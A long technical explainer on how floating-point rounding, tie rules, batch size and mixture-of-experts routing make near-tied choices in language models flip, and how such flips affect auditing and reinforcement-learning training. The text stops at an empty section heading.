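# Near-tied choices in AI systems: how small numerical differences change decisions, and how to detect, audit and control it

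## How numerical scores become a choice

Many AI systems choose by computing a score for every option and taking the option with the highest score. An image classifier scores labels, and a language model scores the words it could write next. Computer arithmetic keeps only a limited number of digits, so every score carries a small error. The error is usually harmless because the best option leads by much more than the size of the error. But when two scores are almost equal, a difference in the last digit can change which one is higher. The same system may then give different answers to the same input on different machines.

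This is a practical problem for anyone who has to reproduce a decision or compare two systems. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor who replays a logged output on a machine with a different number format and gets a different one. It also notes that two test runs of one model can disagree on individual questions while their average scores look alike.

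Suppose a system that handles expense claims computes scores of 18.05 for "approve" and 17.95 for "reject" on one claim, and every other option scores far lower. Argmax, the rule that picks the highest-scoring option, selects "approve". The margin, which is the highest score minus the second-highest, is 0.10.

Whether a lead of 0.10 is comfortable depends on the error in the scores. A near-tie is a choice whose margin, the difference between the two highest scores, is no larger than the error in that difference. In an exact tie, the computer has stored the two highest scores as the same number, so argmax cannot separate them by value. A flip occurs when scoring the same input under a different numerical configuration changes the chosen option. The numerical configuration is everything that affects rounding: the number format, the hardware, the software version, the order of operations, and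 the batch size, which is the number of requests the machine processes together.

### From one choice to a whole text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The models that Du and colleagues tested have vocabularies of about 32,000 to 152,000 tokens. The simplest way to turn logits into text is greedy decoding, which picks the token with the highest logit (the argmax) at every step. The usual alternative, sampling, converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. People expect greedy decoding, unlike sampling, to produce the same text every time from the same prompt.

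Once the system has picked a token, it adds that token to the text and computes the next logits from the longer text, so each choice becomes part of the input for every later one. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. After the words "Two-thirds of the remainder are to", the model continued with "her" under plain greedy decoding, but with "family" when the prompt was padded with filler that in theory should change nothing. From that token on, the two runs were completing different sentences. Only the first difference counts as a flip, because later differences may just be what the model would write after a different opening, even in perfect arithmetic.

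### How a computer stores a score

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with a decimal format that has three significant digits. The format can store 3,450 exactly, as 3.45 × 10³. But 1,230 plus 23.4 is 1,253.4, which needs five digits, so the format stores 1,250 and the remaining 3.4 is permanently lost.

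Real formats do the same with binary digits. FP32 stores 23 fraction bits, FP16 stores 10, and BF16 stores 7. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently. BF16 gives 8 bits to the exponent, so it can represent numbers about as large as FP32 can (roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸). FP16 gives the exponent 5 bits and has a maximum of 65,504, but its steps are finer. Language models often run in FP16 or BF16 because each needs half the memory of FP32.

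The number of fraction bits sets the spacing between adjacent storable numbers, and this spacing doubles at each power of two. Between 16 and 32, BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart (16 divided by 2⁷). A score that falls between two of them rounds to the nearer one. A score of 18.05 lies between 18.0 and 18.125, and a score of 17.95 lies between 17.875 and 18.0, so both round to 18.0.

| Format | Fraction bits | Spacing between 16 and 32 | Stored value of 18.05 | Stored value of 17.95 | Margin |
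|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.125 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.015625 | 18.046875 | 17.953125 | 0.09375 |
| FP32 | 23 | about 0.0000019 | about 18.0499992 | about 17.9500008 | about 0.0999985 |

"Approve" wins in FP16, but in BF16 the margin of 0.10 disappears, leaving a tie. Logits in working models also fall on this coarse grid. The smallest nonzero margin Khan and R found across 18,689 token positions was 0.125. Exact ties are therefore normal in BF16. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reports them at a median of about 1% of greedy steps in the models it examined.

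When the top scores are exactly equal, the software's tie rule determines the outcome. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, the argmax function returns the first of the tied options in list order, according to the reference page *torch.argmax*. If "reject" comes before "approve" in the list, the BF16 system rejects the claim, even though the order of the list has nothing to do with the claim's merits.

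Software does not always break ties by taking the first option. In the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch 1.6 reported getting the last of four equal values, and another user recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this. In MindSpore, Huawei's neural-network library, argmax may return something other than the first maximum on the company's Ascend chips. Programmers who need the several highest scores often use a "top-k" function instead, which has weaker guarantees. The positions that PyTorch's *torch.topk* returns for tied elements can differ from one call to the next. NVIDIA's documentation page *Top-K* defines named levels of determinism for its own routine. At the loosest level, the routine may return any valid selection among the tied elements. At the "run_to_run" level, the same input on the same GPU gives the same selection each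 time, but NVIDIA presents the stricter levels as a commitment for later releases because the code does not offer them yet. A tie rule can therefore depend on the version, the chip and the function. Even a fixed rule only decides exact ties, and the choice still jumps from one option to the other when their scores cross.

A tie in the recorded scores is also poor evidence that the options were equal. *Exact on Paper* (2026), a study of shortcuts in serving language models, tried to rank answers by their smallest margin, but that margin was exactly zero for 38% of the items because the software returned log-probabilities at BF16 resolution. Those zeros include both true ties and real gaps of different sizes, and nobody can tell them apart from the record alone.

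### Why the order of addition matters

So far the example has involved a single rounding, at the moment the computer stores the finished score. But rounding happens at every addition along the way, and this makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab shows it with two lines of Python, where 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0
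- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1

In exact arithmetic, (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 and 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) both equal 0.1. Python stores these numbers in a 64-bit format in which neighbouring values near 1e20 are 16,384 apart. In the first expression, adding 0.1 to 1e20 therefore rounds back to 1e20, and subtracting 1e20 gives 0. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1.

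The numbers needn't be that extreme. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers, none larger than 1, that add up to exactly zero, then shuffled them 10,000 times and summed them after each shuffle. This produced 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

A logit is a long sum. In TinyLlama, one of the small models that Du and colleagues studied, the last step alone adds up 2,048 products for each token, and the earlier layers compute many more such sums. A graphics processor typically splits a sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and then combines the results. How it splits the sum, and therefore the order of the additions, can depend on the hardware, the library and the batch size. All of these orders are legitimate, and in general no single one is correct. The rounding error that builds up during the additions comes on top of the error from the final rounding, and its size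 needs to be measured for each system.

### When a rounding difference flips the choice

A flip requires errors in the scores, but not every error causes one. Du and colleagues state and prove the exact condition, which takes only a line of algebra.

Suppose two numerical configurations score the same input. Let *a* be the option that leads under the first configuration, with score z(a), and let *b* be any rival, with score z(b). Write d(a) and d(b) for the amounts by which the two scores change on moving to the second configuration. Assume for now that neither configuration has an exact tie for first place. Then the choice flips if and only if some rival *b* satisfies

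d(b) − d(a) > z(a) − z(b).

The condition is that the change in the rival's score, minus the change in the leader's score, exceeds the original gap between them. A rival *b* overtakes *a* exactly when its new score is higher, that is, when z(b) + d(b) > z(a) + d(a), and rearranging this gives the condition. If at least one rival meets it, *a* no longer has the highest score and the choice changes; otherwise *a* still has the highest score.

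An option in third place can become the choice if its score moves far enough to pass the top two. Felicio found flips of this kind in compressed language models. A check that looks only at the top two scores can therefore miss some flips.

In the expense example, storing the scores in BF16 lowers "approve" by 0.05 and raises "reject" by 0.05. Together these changes close the original gap of 0.10, so the scores tie exactly and the outcome depends on the tie rule. Rounding finished scores to the nearest storable number can turn a lead into a tie but cannot reverse it, because rounding never moves a smaller number above a larger one. A reversal requires errors that arise earlier, in the sums that produce the scores.

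Using the exact condition requires knowing how much each score changed, but often we know only a limit on the size of the changes. Suppose no score moves by more than *e* in either direction. In the worst case, the leader drops by *e* while a rival climbs by *e*, so d(b) − d(a) is at most 2*e*. Every rival trails the leader by at least the margin, so the choice cannot flip if the margin is above 2*e*.

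Rounding to nearest moves a score by at most half the spacing, which gives concrete numbers for the last step. Between 16 and 32, *e* is 0.0625 in BF16 and 0.0078125 in FP16, so the safe margins start just above 0.125 and 0.015625 respectively. The margin of 0.10 fails the BF16 test and passes the FP16 test with room to spare. (This covers the final rounding only. A realistic *e* has to include the error from the sums as well.)

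The 2*e* rule is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If a change of hardware raises both scores by 0.3, to 18.35 and 18.25, then *e* is 0.3 and the rule requires a margin above 0.6. Yet "approve" still leads by 0.10, because the two changes cancel. The margin can also widen, if the leader's score rises while the rival's falls. Felicio compared language models with compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of themselves and looked at the positions with small margins. In the median of 372 cases, the disturbance narrowed the margin at 50.4% of those positions, so about half the time it pushed the leader further ahead. Most of the disturbances were much larger than rounding, but rounding can also either narrow or widen a margin.

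Du and colleagues give another reason why the rule is loose. The limit *e* has to hold for every token in the vocabulary, and the token whose score moves most is rarely one of the two in contention. Khan and R use a tighter quantity. They run the model both ways on the same text and, at each position, compute d(b) − d(a) for each rival b of the leader a among the top 16 tokens, keeping the largest value. If the margin is at least that large, none of those rivals can overtake the leader. The subtraction cancels any error common to both tokens' scores. The method requires computing both sets of scores, so in practice the quantity is used to calibrate a threshold beforehand on sample texts.

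It is less clear how much the cancelling matters. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied random inputs by random matrices, once alone and once in a batch of 16, and treated the 1,024 outputs as scores. If the errors in different scores were independent, their measured size would have predicted flips in 1.36% of trials in BF16 and 0.17% in FP16, but none occurred in 10,000 trials. Yashwanth attributes this to the errors moving together across scores, so that they mostly cancel. That fits the algebra but is probably not the full explanation, because the prediction missed by more in BF16, where the measured correlation was much weaker than in FP16. A single multiplication of random numbers is also very different from a working language model, where flips do occur. Still, the experiment supports the conclusion that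 the size of the errors alone is a poor predictor of flips.

### Repeatable, accurate and stable

People often call a system "deterministic" without saying what they mean. A choice is repeatable if the same input, run under stated conditions, always gives the same choice. It is accurate if it matches the choice that exact arithmetic would give for the same model and input. It is stable if small changes to the input, such as slightly different wording, do not change the choice. Accuracy here describes only the computation, so an accurate choice can still be a bad answer.

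A system can be repeatable without being accurate or stable, as the expense system in BF16 shows. Suppose "reject" comes first in the list and the tie rule takes the first option. The system then rejects this claim on every run, so it is repeatable. It isn't accurate, because "approve" has the higher exact score (18.05 against 17.95). It also isn't stable. If the employee rewords the claim in a way that raises the exact score of "approve" from 18.05 to 18.07, BF16 stores that score as 18.125 instead of 18.0, and the system approves the claim on every run.

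Khan and R tested whether a repeatable method is also more accurate. Their reference method, which generates one token at a time, gave identical text when they reran it on 60 prompts. They then compared its choices at 5,380 positions with those of an FP32 copy of the model, used as a stand-in for exact arithmetic, and found 34 differences. A faster method that checks several guessed tokens at once differed from the FP32 copy at 24 positions, and a method that pads the text differed at 29. These counts are too small to rank the methods, and they come from one small model on one graphics card, but they give no evidence that the repeatable method is closer to exact arithmetic.

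Whether a system counts as repeatable depends on the stated conditions. Du and colleagues got bit-identical results whenever they reran a model in BF16, and likewise in FP16, yet the two formats gave different texts on 59 of 100 maths problems with TinyLlama. Each format was repeatable by itself, but where the two disagreed, at most one of them can have matched exact arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a shared server will typically return exactly the same results for exactly the same set of requests, but it isn't repeatable for a user, who sees only one of those requests and can't control the others.

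More precise arithmetic does not make a choice stable against changes in the input. In FP32, the expense system computes its margin accurately, at almost exactly 0.10, and approves the claim. If a new wording then raises the score of "reject" by 0.11, the choice changes, as it would in exact arithmetic. The flip condition applies in the same way whether the changes in the scores come from rounding or from the input. Felicio notes that margins also determine how much noise a decision can withstand in randomized smoothing, a technique that makes a classifier more robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the input. A small margin leaves a choice vulnerable to both rounding and input changes, but extra fraction bits help only with rounding.

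## Finding every point where a system picks one option

The expense system makes one visible choice per claim, so it has only one margin to check. A deployed assistant makes thousands of choices per reply, most of which are not visible in the text. Whoever is responsible for the assistant needs to list those choices before measuring anything.

A workable method is to follow one request from arrival to final action and list each point where the software keeps some options and drops others. In the code, these points are calls to argmax, sort or top-k functions, random draws, and comparisons with a fixed number. Each entry needs to include the options, their scores and the rule for breaking ties.

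### Choices in the text and around it

The most obvious entry is next-token selection, where the options are the whole vocabulary and the score is the logit. Systems that sample often trim the vocabulary first. Top-k trimming keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, so its result depends on the cut-off gap, the difference between the scores ranked k and k + 1. Top-p trimming keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.90 and the three most likely tokens total 0.9001, the fourth token is excluded. If rounding lowers that total to 0.8999, the fourth token is included and can be selected. When the total equals p exactly, the tie rule is whether the software tests for "at least p" or "more than p".

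A classifier threshold compares a single score with a constant, so an error that raises every score by the same amount can push a score over the threshold, even though it would leave an argmax unchanged. Whether the code uses ">" or "≥" decides what happens when the score exactly equals the threshold. Training software also uses thresholds. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model from the company Zyphra. During its training, text earned no reward if it contained a stretch that compressed to less than 5% of its original size (exactly 5% passed), because such a stretch is almost certainly repetition.

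When a model writes its tool calls as text, an agent's choice of tool is an ordinary next-token selection, made at the first token where the tool names differ. If two tools are called "search_web" and "search_mail", the token after "search_" determines which one runs. A flip there matters far more than a flip between two synonyms, although the arithmetic is identical. Other systems score the tools with a separate classifier, whose argmax is another selection point to list.

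Some systems write several plans or answers and use a second model to judge them. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), Shopee's language-model team trained a judge that labels a pair of answers "A", "B" or "TIE", since a judge with only two labels has to name a winner even when the answers are equally good. When the team used this judge to train its main model, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it was better than the reference or tied with it, and 0 if it was worse. This rule does not remove near-ties, because the judge still picks its label from token scores. A rounding difference between the scores for "TIE" and the label for "worse" can change the reward from 1 to 0.

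Search, planning, retrieval and voting add more points where a system chooses between options. At each step, beam search keeps the few partial texts with the highest total log-probability. Tree search repeatedly follows the branch with the best estimated value, usually after adding a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Document retrieval keeps the few passages most similar to the query. Majority voting, by contrast, compares whole-number counts, which have no rounding error, but exact ties are common. For example, sixteen sampled answers can easily split eight to eight.

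The serving software also makes choices. *Miles v0.1* (2026) documents RadixArk's training system, which sends each new session to the copy of the model with the fewest active requests. Several copies will often tie for the fewest. This choice can affect the text indirectly, because it determines which requests share a batch, and the batch size can change the rounding in every later score.

### Sampling with a fixed seed is also an argmax

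Sampled text belongs on the list too. A computer calculates a random draw from a seed, and once the seed is fixed, one common method of calculating it is exactly an argmax, so the choice has a margin.

The Gumbel-max method works as follows. For each token i with logit z(i), the software takes a random number u(i) between 0 and 1 from the seeded generator and computes

g(i) = −ln(−ln u(i)).

It then adds g(i) to z(i)/T, where T is the temperature (higher values make the draw more random), and picks the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, each token is picked in proportion to its probability.

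To see why, let T be 1 and give each token a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with rate exp(z(i)). By a standard property of exponential waiting times, token i finishes first with probability exp(z(i)) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens, which is the probability the model assigns to it. We can generate each waiting time as −ln u(i) divided by exp(z(i)). Its negative logarithm is z(i) + g(i), so the token with the shortest wait has the highest noisy score.

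In the earlier expense claim, the logits are 18.05 for "approve" and 17.95 for "reject". Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives u = 0.30 for "approve" and 0.33 for "reject". The noise is then about −0.186 and −0.103, and the noisy scores are 17.864 and 17.847. "Approve" wins, but the noise has cut its lead from 0.10 to about 0.018. If the system uses the same seed but stores the logits in BF16, both logits round to 18.0 before it adds the noise. The noisy scores are then 17.814 and 17.897, and "reject" wins.

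For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, a small error d in the difference between their scores (after division by T) changes the sampled choice for a share of seeds close to p(1 − p) × |d|. With an error of 0.01, that is 0.25% of seeds for an even split and 0.09% for a 90–10 split. Under greedy decoding, the same error can never overturn a 90–10 split, which has a margin of about 2.2, but it always flips a choice with a margin of 0.005 if it favors the lower-scoring option. Sampling therefore makes the closest choices less likely to flip in such cases, but gives every uncertain token a small chance of flipping.

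Not all samplers use Gumbel noise. Another method lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose segment contains the random number. A near-tie is then a random number that lands next to a boundary, and the flip goes to the neighbouring token in the vocabulary list, which may be nothing like the runner-up. The inventory should therefore name the sampling method as well as the seed. (An auditor who knows both can also use the shared seed to check a recorded choice.)

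### How a router picks experts

Some choices sit inside the network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers of an ordinary, or "dense", network with many parallel sub-networks called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The part that selects them is the router. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, describe the procedure in the Qwen3 models, which has four steps:

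1. The router multiplies the token's internal vector x by a matrix of weights, which gives a score s(i) for each expert.
2. A top-k function keeps the K experts with the highest scores.
3. The router converts the K kept scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of expert i is exp(s(i)) divided by the sum of exp(s(j)) over the kept experts.
4. The layer adds up the outputs of the kept experts, each multiplied by its weight.

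Everything here except step 2 varies smoothly with the input. Suppose a router gives four experts scores of 2.000, 1.000, 0.999 and −1.000 and keeps the top two. Experts 1 and 2 then get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Real experts output long vectors, but if experts 1, 2 and 3 output the single numbers 1, 3 and −2, the layer's output is about 1.54.

Suppose a different order of additions raises the score of expert 3 by 0.002, to 1.001. The system now selects experts 1 and 3, and the output drops to 0.19. The same error on expert 2, which was already selected, would have changed the output by less than 0.001. The change in routing makes the effect of the error more than a thousand times larger because the token now passes through a different set of weights. The near-tie at the cut-off is the one that matters, since experts 1 and 2 could swap places without any jump in the output.

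ZAYA1-8B keeps only one of the 16 experts in each layer, so its routing is an argmax, and a change in the choice replaces the whole expert output. Its router adds a learned adjustment to each score to spread work evenly across the experts. An inventory needs to record the adjusted scores, because those are the ones the router compares.

A flip rarely stays in one layer. The changed output goes into every later layer, including their routers, and later tokens also draw on it through the attention mechanism. (Some attention designs contain a further choice, a top-k selection of which earlier tokens to use.)

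### How often two engines pick different experts

In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat with the same weights and in BF16 on two engines, the software packages that run a model. The model has 24 layers, and each router keeps four experts. One engine was vLLM, which is built for fast generation, and the other was Hugging Face Transformers, which stood in for a training engine. At 6,000 positions with identical preceding text, the researchers recorded which experts each engine chose and how far the log-probabilities of the leading tokens differed.

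The engines disagreed in an average of 3.69 of the 24 layers per position, or about 15% of routing choices. Only 8.0% of positions matched in every layer. If the disagreements were independent, fewer than 2% of positions would match throughout, so they must cluster on certain positions. Such clustering would be expected if an early flip disturbs the routers after it. The 3.69 average therefore includes both original near-ties and the later disagreements they caused.

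The output scores differed more where more layers disagreed:

| Layers with different experts | Log-probabilities that differ by more than 1 |
|---|---|
| Dense comparison model (no routing) | 0.0001% |
| 0 | 0.47% |
| 1 | 0.68% |
| 2–3 | 1.11% |
| 4–6 | 1.65% |
| 7 or more | 3.73% |

A difference of 1 in log-probability means that one engine gives the token about 2.7 times as much probability as the other. The standard deviation of the differences also rose, from 0.240 with no disagreeing layers to 0.457 with seven or more. The trend held when Yu and colleagues counted only disagreements where the cut-off gap was above 0.001.

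Routing at the current position cannot explain all of the variation, though. Where all 24 layers agreed, the standard deviation was still three times that of the dense model (0.079). Yu and colleagues suggest that flips at earlier tokens may carry over, but they could not confirm this or rule it out because only 0.25% of tokens followed text with no routing disagreement. They also sorted positions by the flips that occurred, without forcing any, so some positions may be more sensitive to small numerical differences and therefore have both more flips and larger differences. The dense model is also a different network, with 14 billion parameters, so it is only a rough baseline.

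Ma and colleagues found similar results in a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, using different engines (SGLang and Megatron) on answers to 2,048 maths problems. About 10% of routing choices differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Routing flips are therefore normal in these models, and most evidently do not change the next token.

### Why this matters in reinforcement learning

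In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, a checker or judge scores them, and a training step makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. For speed, developers usually generate the text on one engine and use another to recompute each token's probability and calculate the update. The basic method assumes that both engines assign the same probabilities. When they don't, the model is in effect learning from text written by a slightly different model. This is called a training-inference mismatch.

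The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio: its probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the generating engine. A token with a probability of 0.10 in the training engine and 0.02 in the generating engine counts five times, so a few large disagreements can dominate the update. In a mixture-of-experts model partway through training, Yu and colleagues found that tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of the ratios. Developers therefore often cap the ratio, a method called truncated importance sampling, though this introduces some bias.

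Capping does not change which experts are trained. A token's update reaches only the experts that the training engine selects for it. After a flip, an expert that helped to write the answer may get no update through that layer, while an expert that took no part gets one. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Router Drift Control* that this cannot be detected from token probabilities. If two experts give the same output for some input, swapping them trains a different expert but leaves every token probability unchanged. For the inventory, the log therefore has to include the chosen experts as well as the logits.

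Differences between the two engines can make training collapse. Ma and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch of answers, and three of their runs collapsed, at steps 60, 105 and 105. One of the three already used truncated importance sampling. By the end of the run that failed first, the two engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. *Miles v0.1* warns that a divergence between the engines can corrupt the update without producing any error.

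### Rollout Routing Replay

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to stop the training engine from choosing. In Rollout Routing Replay, the generating engine records which experts it used for every token in every layer ("rollout" is the term for a generated answer). The training engine then uses those experts, whatever its own router would have picked. It still computes the weights from its own scores:

weight of expert i = r(i) exp(s(i)) / Σ r(j) exp(s(j)),

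where r(i) is 1 if the record contains expert i and 0 otherwise, and s(i) is the training engine's score. In the four-expert example, the record lists experts 1 and 2, so the training engine keeps them even though expert 3 now scores higher, and the output returns to 1.54. Because the current scores still set the weights, the router can go on learning.

Replay cut the estimated KL divergence between the two engines from about 0.0015 to 0.00075, compared with 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. (KL divergence is the average log ratio between two probability distributions, and it is zero when they match.) The number of tokens with large disagreements fell about tenfold. Replay changes only the routes, so at least half of the divergence here came from routing. Yu and colleagues' measurement doesn't isolate routing's share in this way, but they used a different model and different engines, so the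 proportion may not carry over to their results.

None of the runs with replay collapsed within their 180 steps. For a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions, the best average score on four maths tests was 71.8 with replay, 66.2 with truncated importance sampling and 62.2 with neither. Adding truncated importance sampling to replay brought no gain. Throughput fell by about 3%. The runs without replay collapsed early, so they had less time to reach their best scores.

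Developers adopted the method quickly. The Shopee team, working with a hundred-billion-parameter-class model, reported that replay cut the log-probability discrepancy from the order of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. They had tried FP16 as an alternative, but it overflowed at that size. Washbourne and colleagues say that, of the changes specific to mixture-of-experts models, replay was the most important for keeping ZAYA1-8B's training stable. They combined it with FP32 arithmetic for the same short list of operations in both engines and measured a remaining KL divergence of 0.00013. They give no separate figure for replay, so its contribution to that result is unclear.

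Record-keeping is harder for agents that use tools, because the generating engine reuses stored results for earlier text between turns instead of recomputing them, so the routes for that text have to be stored too. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a cache that keeps the chosen experts from earlier turns alongside the other stored results. *T1* (2026), on an agent that works in a command-line terminal, notes that the basic replay functions already existed, but that its developers had to add ways to capture routes, align them across turns and handle failures. The overhead depends heavily on the software. In *Relax*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) report 1.9% in their own training system and 32% in veRL, a widely used alternative, under the same configuration.

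Replay makes both engines use the same experts, but it does not make their arithmetic agree. *Stale but Stable* (2026) lists four things that may still differ between the engines: the internal vectors, the router scores, the experts' weights and the later layers.

Researchers also disagree about whether to force the old route. Ma and colleagues argue that replay trains exactly the experts that produced the answer and avoids noisy updates to the others. Jin and colleagues object that it omits the contribution of experts that the current router would select, which biases the update. They instead leave the training engine's routes unchanged and discard the answers where routing has drifted most. To measure drift, they compare how often the two engines used each expert, for each answer and layer, and calculate the total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences). They then average it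 over the layers and drop the 8% of answers with the highest averages.

Both arguments seem right under different conditions. If the two engines hold the same weights and differ only by rounding, a flipped expert was probably close to the cut-off, and either choice is defensible. But many systems keep training while answers from older versions of the model are still arriving, so the router may have changed since those answers were written. A recorded expert may now score far below the cut-off, and replay then enforces an outdated decision. Jin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With one update per batch, replay helped little. The best score on the AIME 2024 maths competition fell from 77.7 to 74.9, and on AIME 2025 it rose from 65.2 to 65.4. In fully asynchronous training, where answers lag behind the weights, filtering combined with truncated importance sampling beat replay by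 4.5 points on average across the two competitions. However, their drift measure can miss changes because it compares totals over a whole answer. If one token moves from expert A to expert B and another moves from B to A, the two changes cancel.

### An inventory for one assistant

Imagine that the expense system has become an assistant. It reads a claim, looks up the company's policy, converts currencies with a tool, drafts three replies and sends one. It runs on a mixture-of-experts model with 40 layers and samples with a fixed seed. Its inventory might look like this:

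| Choice | Score | Options | Tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which server takes the claim | Number of active requests | Four servers | Not documented |
| Whether to refer the claim to a person | Fraud score | Refer or continue | Refer at 0.80 or above |
| Which policy passages to read | Similarity to the claim | Keep 5 of 2,000 | Order in the index |
| Which experts process each token | Router score after adjustment | Keep 8 of 64 in each layer | Not documented |
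| Which tokens stay in the draw | Running total of probability | Vocabulary, cut at 0.95 | Stop when the total reaches 0.95 |
| Next token | Logit plus seeded noise | Tokens still in the draw | First in the vocabulary |
| Which tool to call | Same as next token | Tokens that begin the rest of each tool name | First in the vocabulary |
| Which draft to send | Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | Three drafts | Earliest draft |

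The choices in these rows occur at very different rates. If the claim and policy passages fill 2,000 tokens and one draft takes 300, the routers make about 92,000 selections for that draft, because they also run while the model processes the passages. The assistant makes 300 next-token choices in the same draft. It compares the fraud score with its threshold only once, but that comparison decides whether a person ever looks at the claim. The judge's rating also needs attention because it has only ten possible values. With three drafts, exact ties will be routine, and the assistant will often send the earliest draft just because it came first. To find out how the two undocumented rows handle ties, someone has to read the code or give the function equal scores and see what it returns.

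## Estimating the numerical error behind a choice

An engineer can estimate the error in a system's scores by checking the possible causes in order of how often they change. The batch size changes from second to second, and the GPU may change from one request to the next. The software changes with each update, while the number format and quantization usually change only when someone reconfigures the system.

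### Batch size

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per run. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in every run. At token 103, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

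The lab found that the GPU's parallelism, a common explanation for results that vary between runs, isn't the cause. Many cores work at once, and if each added its part to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of the additions would depend on which core finished first. The kernels that compute a language model's scores (a kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the GPU) normally don't add this way, so each repeats exactly when it gets the same batch. When the lab multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times, the results were bit-identical every time.

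The batch varies because a server groups whatever requests arrive together. Each core can add up whole sums by itself when there are many requests, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores. The kernel may also switch to a different instruction on the GPU's tensor cores, its matrix-multiplication units, and that instruction may add in a different order. When the lab used kernels whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical, which is strong evidence that the batch caused the differences.

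The order of addition can also depend on how much of a text the server has already processed. The attention mechanism adds up contributions from earlier tokens, often in blocks. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel with blocks of 32 tokens. It needs four blocks for 128 tokens processed together. If 80 of them are already in the cache and the kernel handles those separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, which changes the grouping. A prompt can therefore get slightly different scores even on an otherwise idle server.

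In Yashwanth's test with random matrices, moving an input from a batch of 1 to a batch of 16 changed the outputs by 0.00117 in BF16 and 0.00053 in FP16 (root mean square). The BF16 change is only 2.2 times as large, although BF16 steps are eight times as large. One possible reason is that the two batch sizes give nearly the same results before the final rounding. Most pairs of results then round to the same stored number, but a few lie near a rounding boundary and end up a full step apart. Coarser steps make these differences larger but rarer, which would give a ratio of about 2.8 (the square root of 8). This would also help explain why the test produced no flips. If so, an average can hide rare full-step differences, so the largest difference is worth recording too.

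### GPU, software and number format

Different GPUs run different kernels, so they also add numbers in different orders. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) tests five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on two NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and H100, and on AMD's MI300X. It uses teacher forcing, which gives every run the same preceding text, and compares the last internal vector before the logits with that of an FP32 run on an H100. For a given number format, the mean squared error was about the same on all three GPUs. The format therefore sets the typical size of the error, and the GPU affects which individual scores go up or down. An engineer can estimate the size of the error on one GPU, but cannot use that estimate to predict which choices will flip on another.

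Software updates can replace one kernel with another, and settings can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that vLLM's attention kernels used TF32, an NVIDIA format with only 10 fraction bits, by default even when the rest of the model ran in FP32. Du and colleagues got the same results with PyTorch's "deterministic" setting on or off, so the setting did not bring BF16 and FP16 closer together.

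The number format has a much larger effect. For Qwen3-14B, Zhu and colleagues measured these errors, averaged over the three GPUs:

| Format | Fraction bits | Mean squared error | Square root of that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0013 | 0.036 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.000026 | 0.0051 |
| TF32 | 10 | 0.000012 | 0.0035 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000000016 | 0.000013 |

By the last column, the BF16 error is about seven times the FP16 error, close to the factor of eight between their step sizes. (These are errors in the internal vector. The errors in the logits can be larger or smaller.)

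The format also affects the stored weights. Du and colleagues ran two copies of TinyLlama entirely in FP32 arithmetic, one with weights stored in BF16 and the other in FP16. The copies produced the same text only 88% of the time, because rounding the weights had already made them slightly different models.

Quantization stores numbers in even fewer bits. It changes the model, and the changed model then makes rounding errors when it runs. Zhu and colleagues isolated these run-time rounding errors by comparing models with 4-bit weights against FP32 runs of the same 4-bit weights. The mean squared errors ranged from 0.000016 to 0.00021, roughly what they had found for ordinary FP16, and 4.4% to 14.5% of answers to medical questions still changed. Compressing only the weights does not add rounding at run time, but compressing the intermediate values or the cache does. Comparing a quantized model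 with the original measures the combined effect of changing the model and rounding at run time.

### How error builds up through the layers

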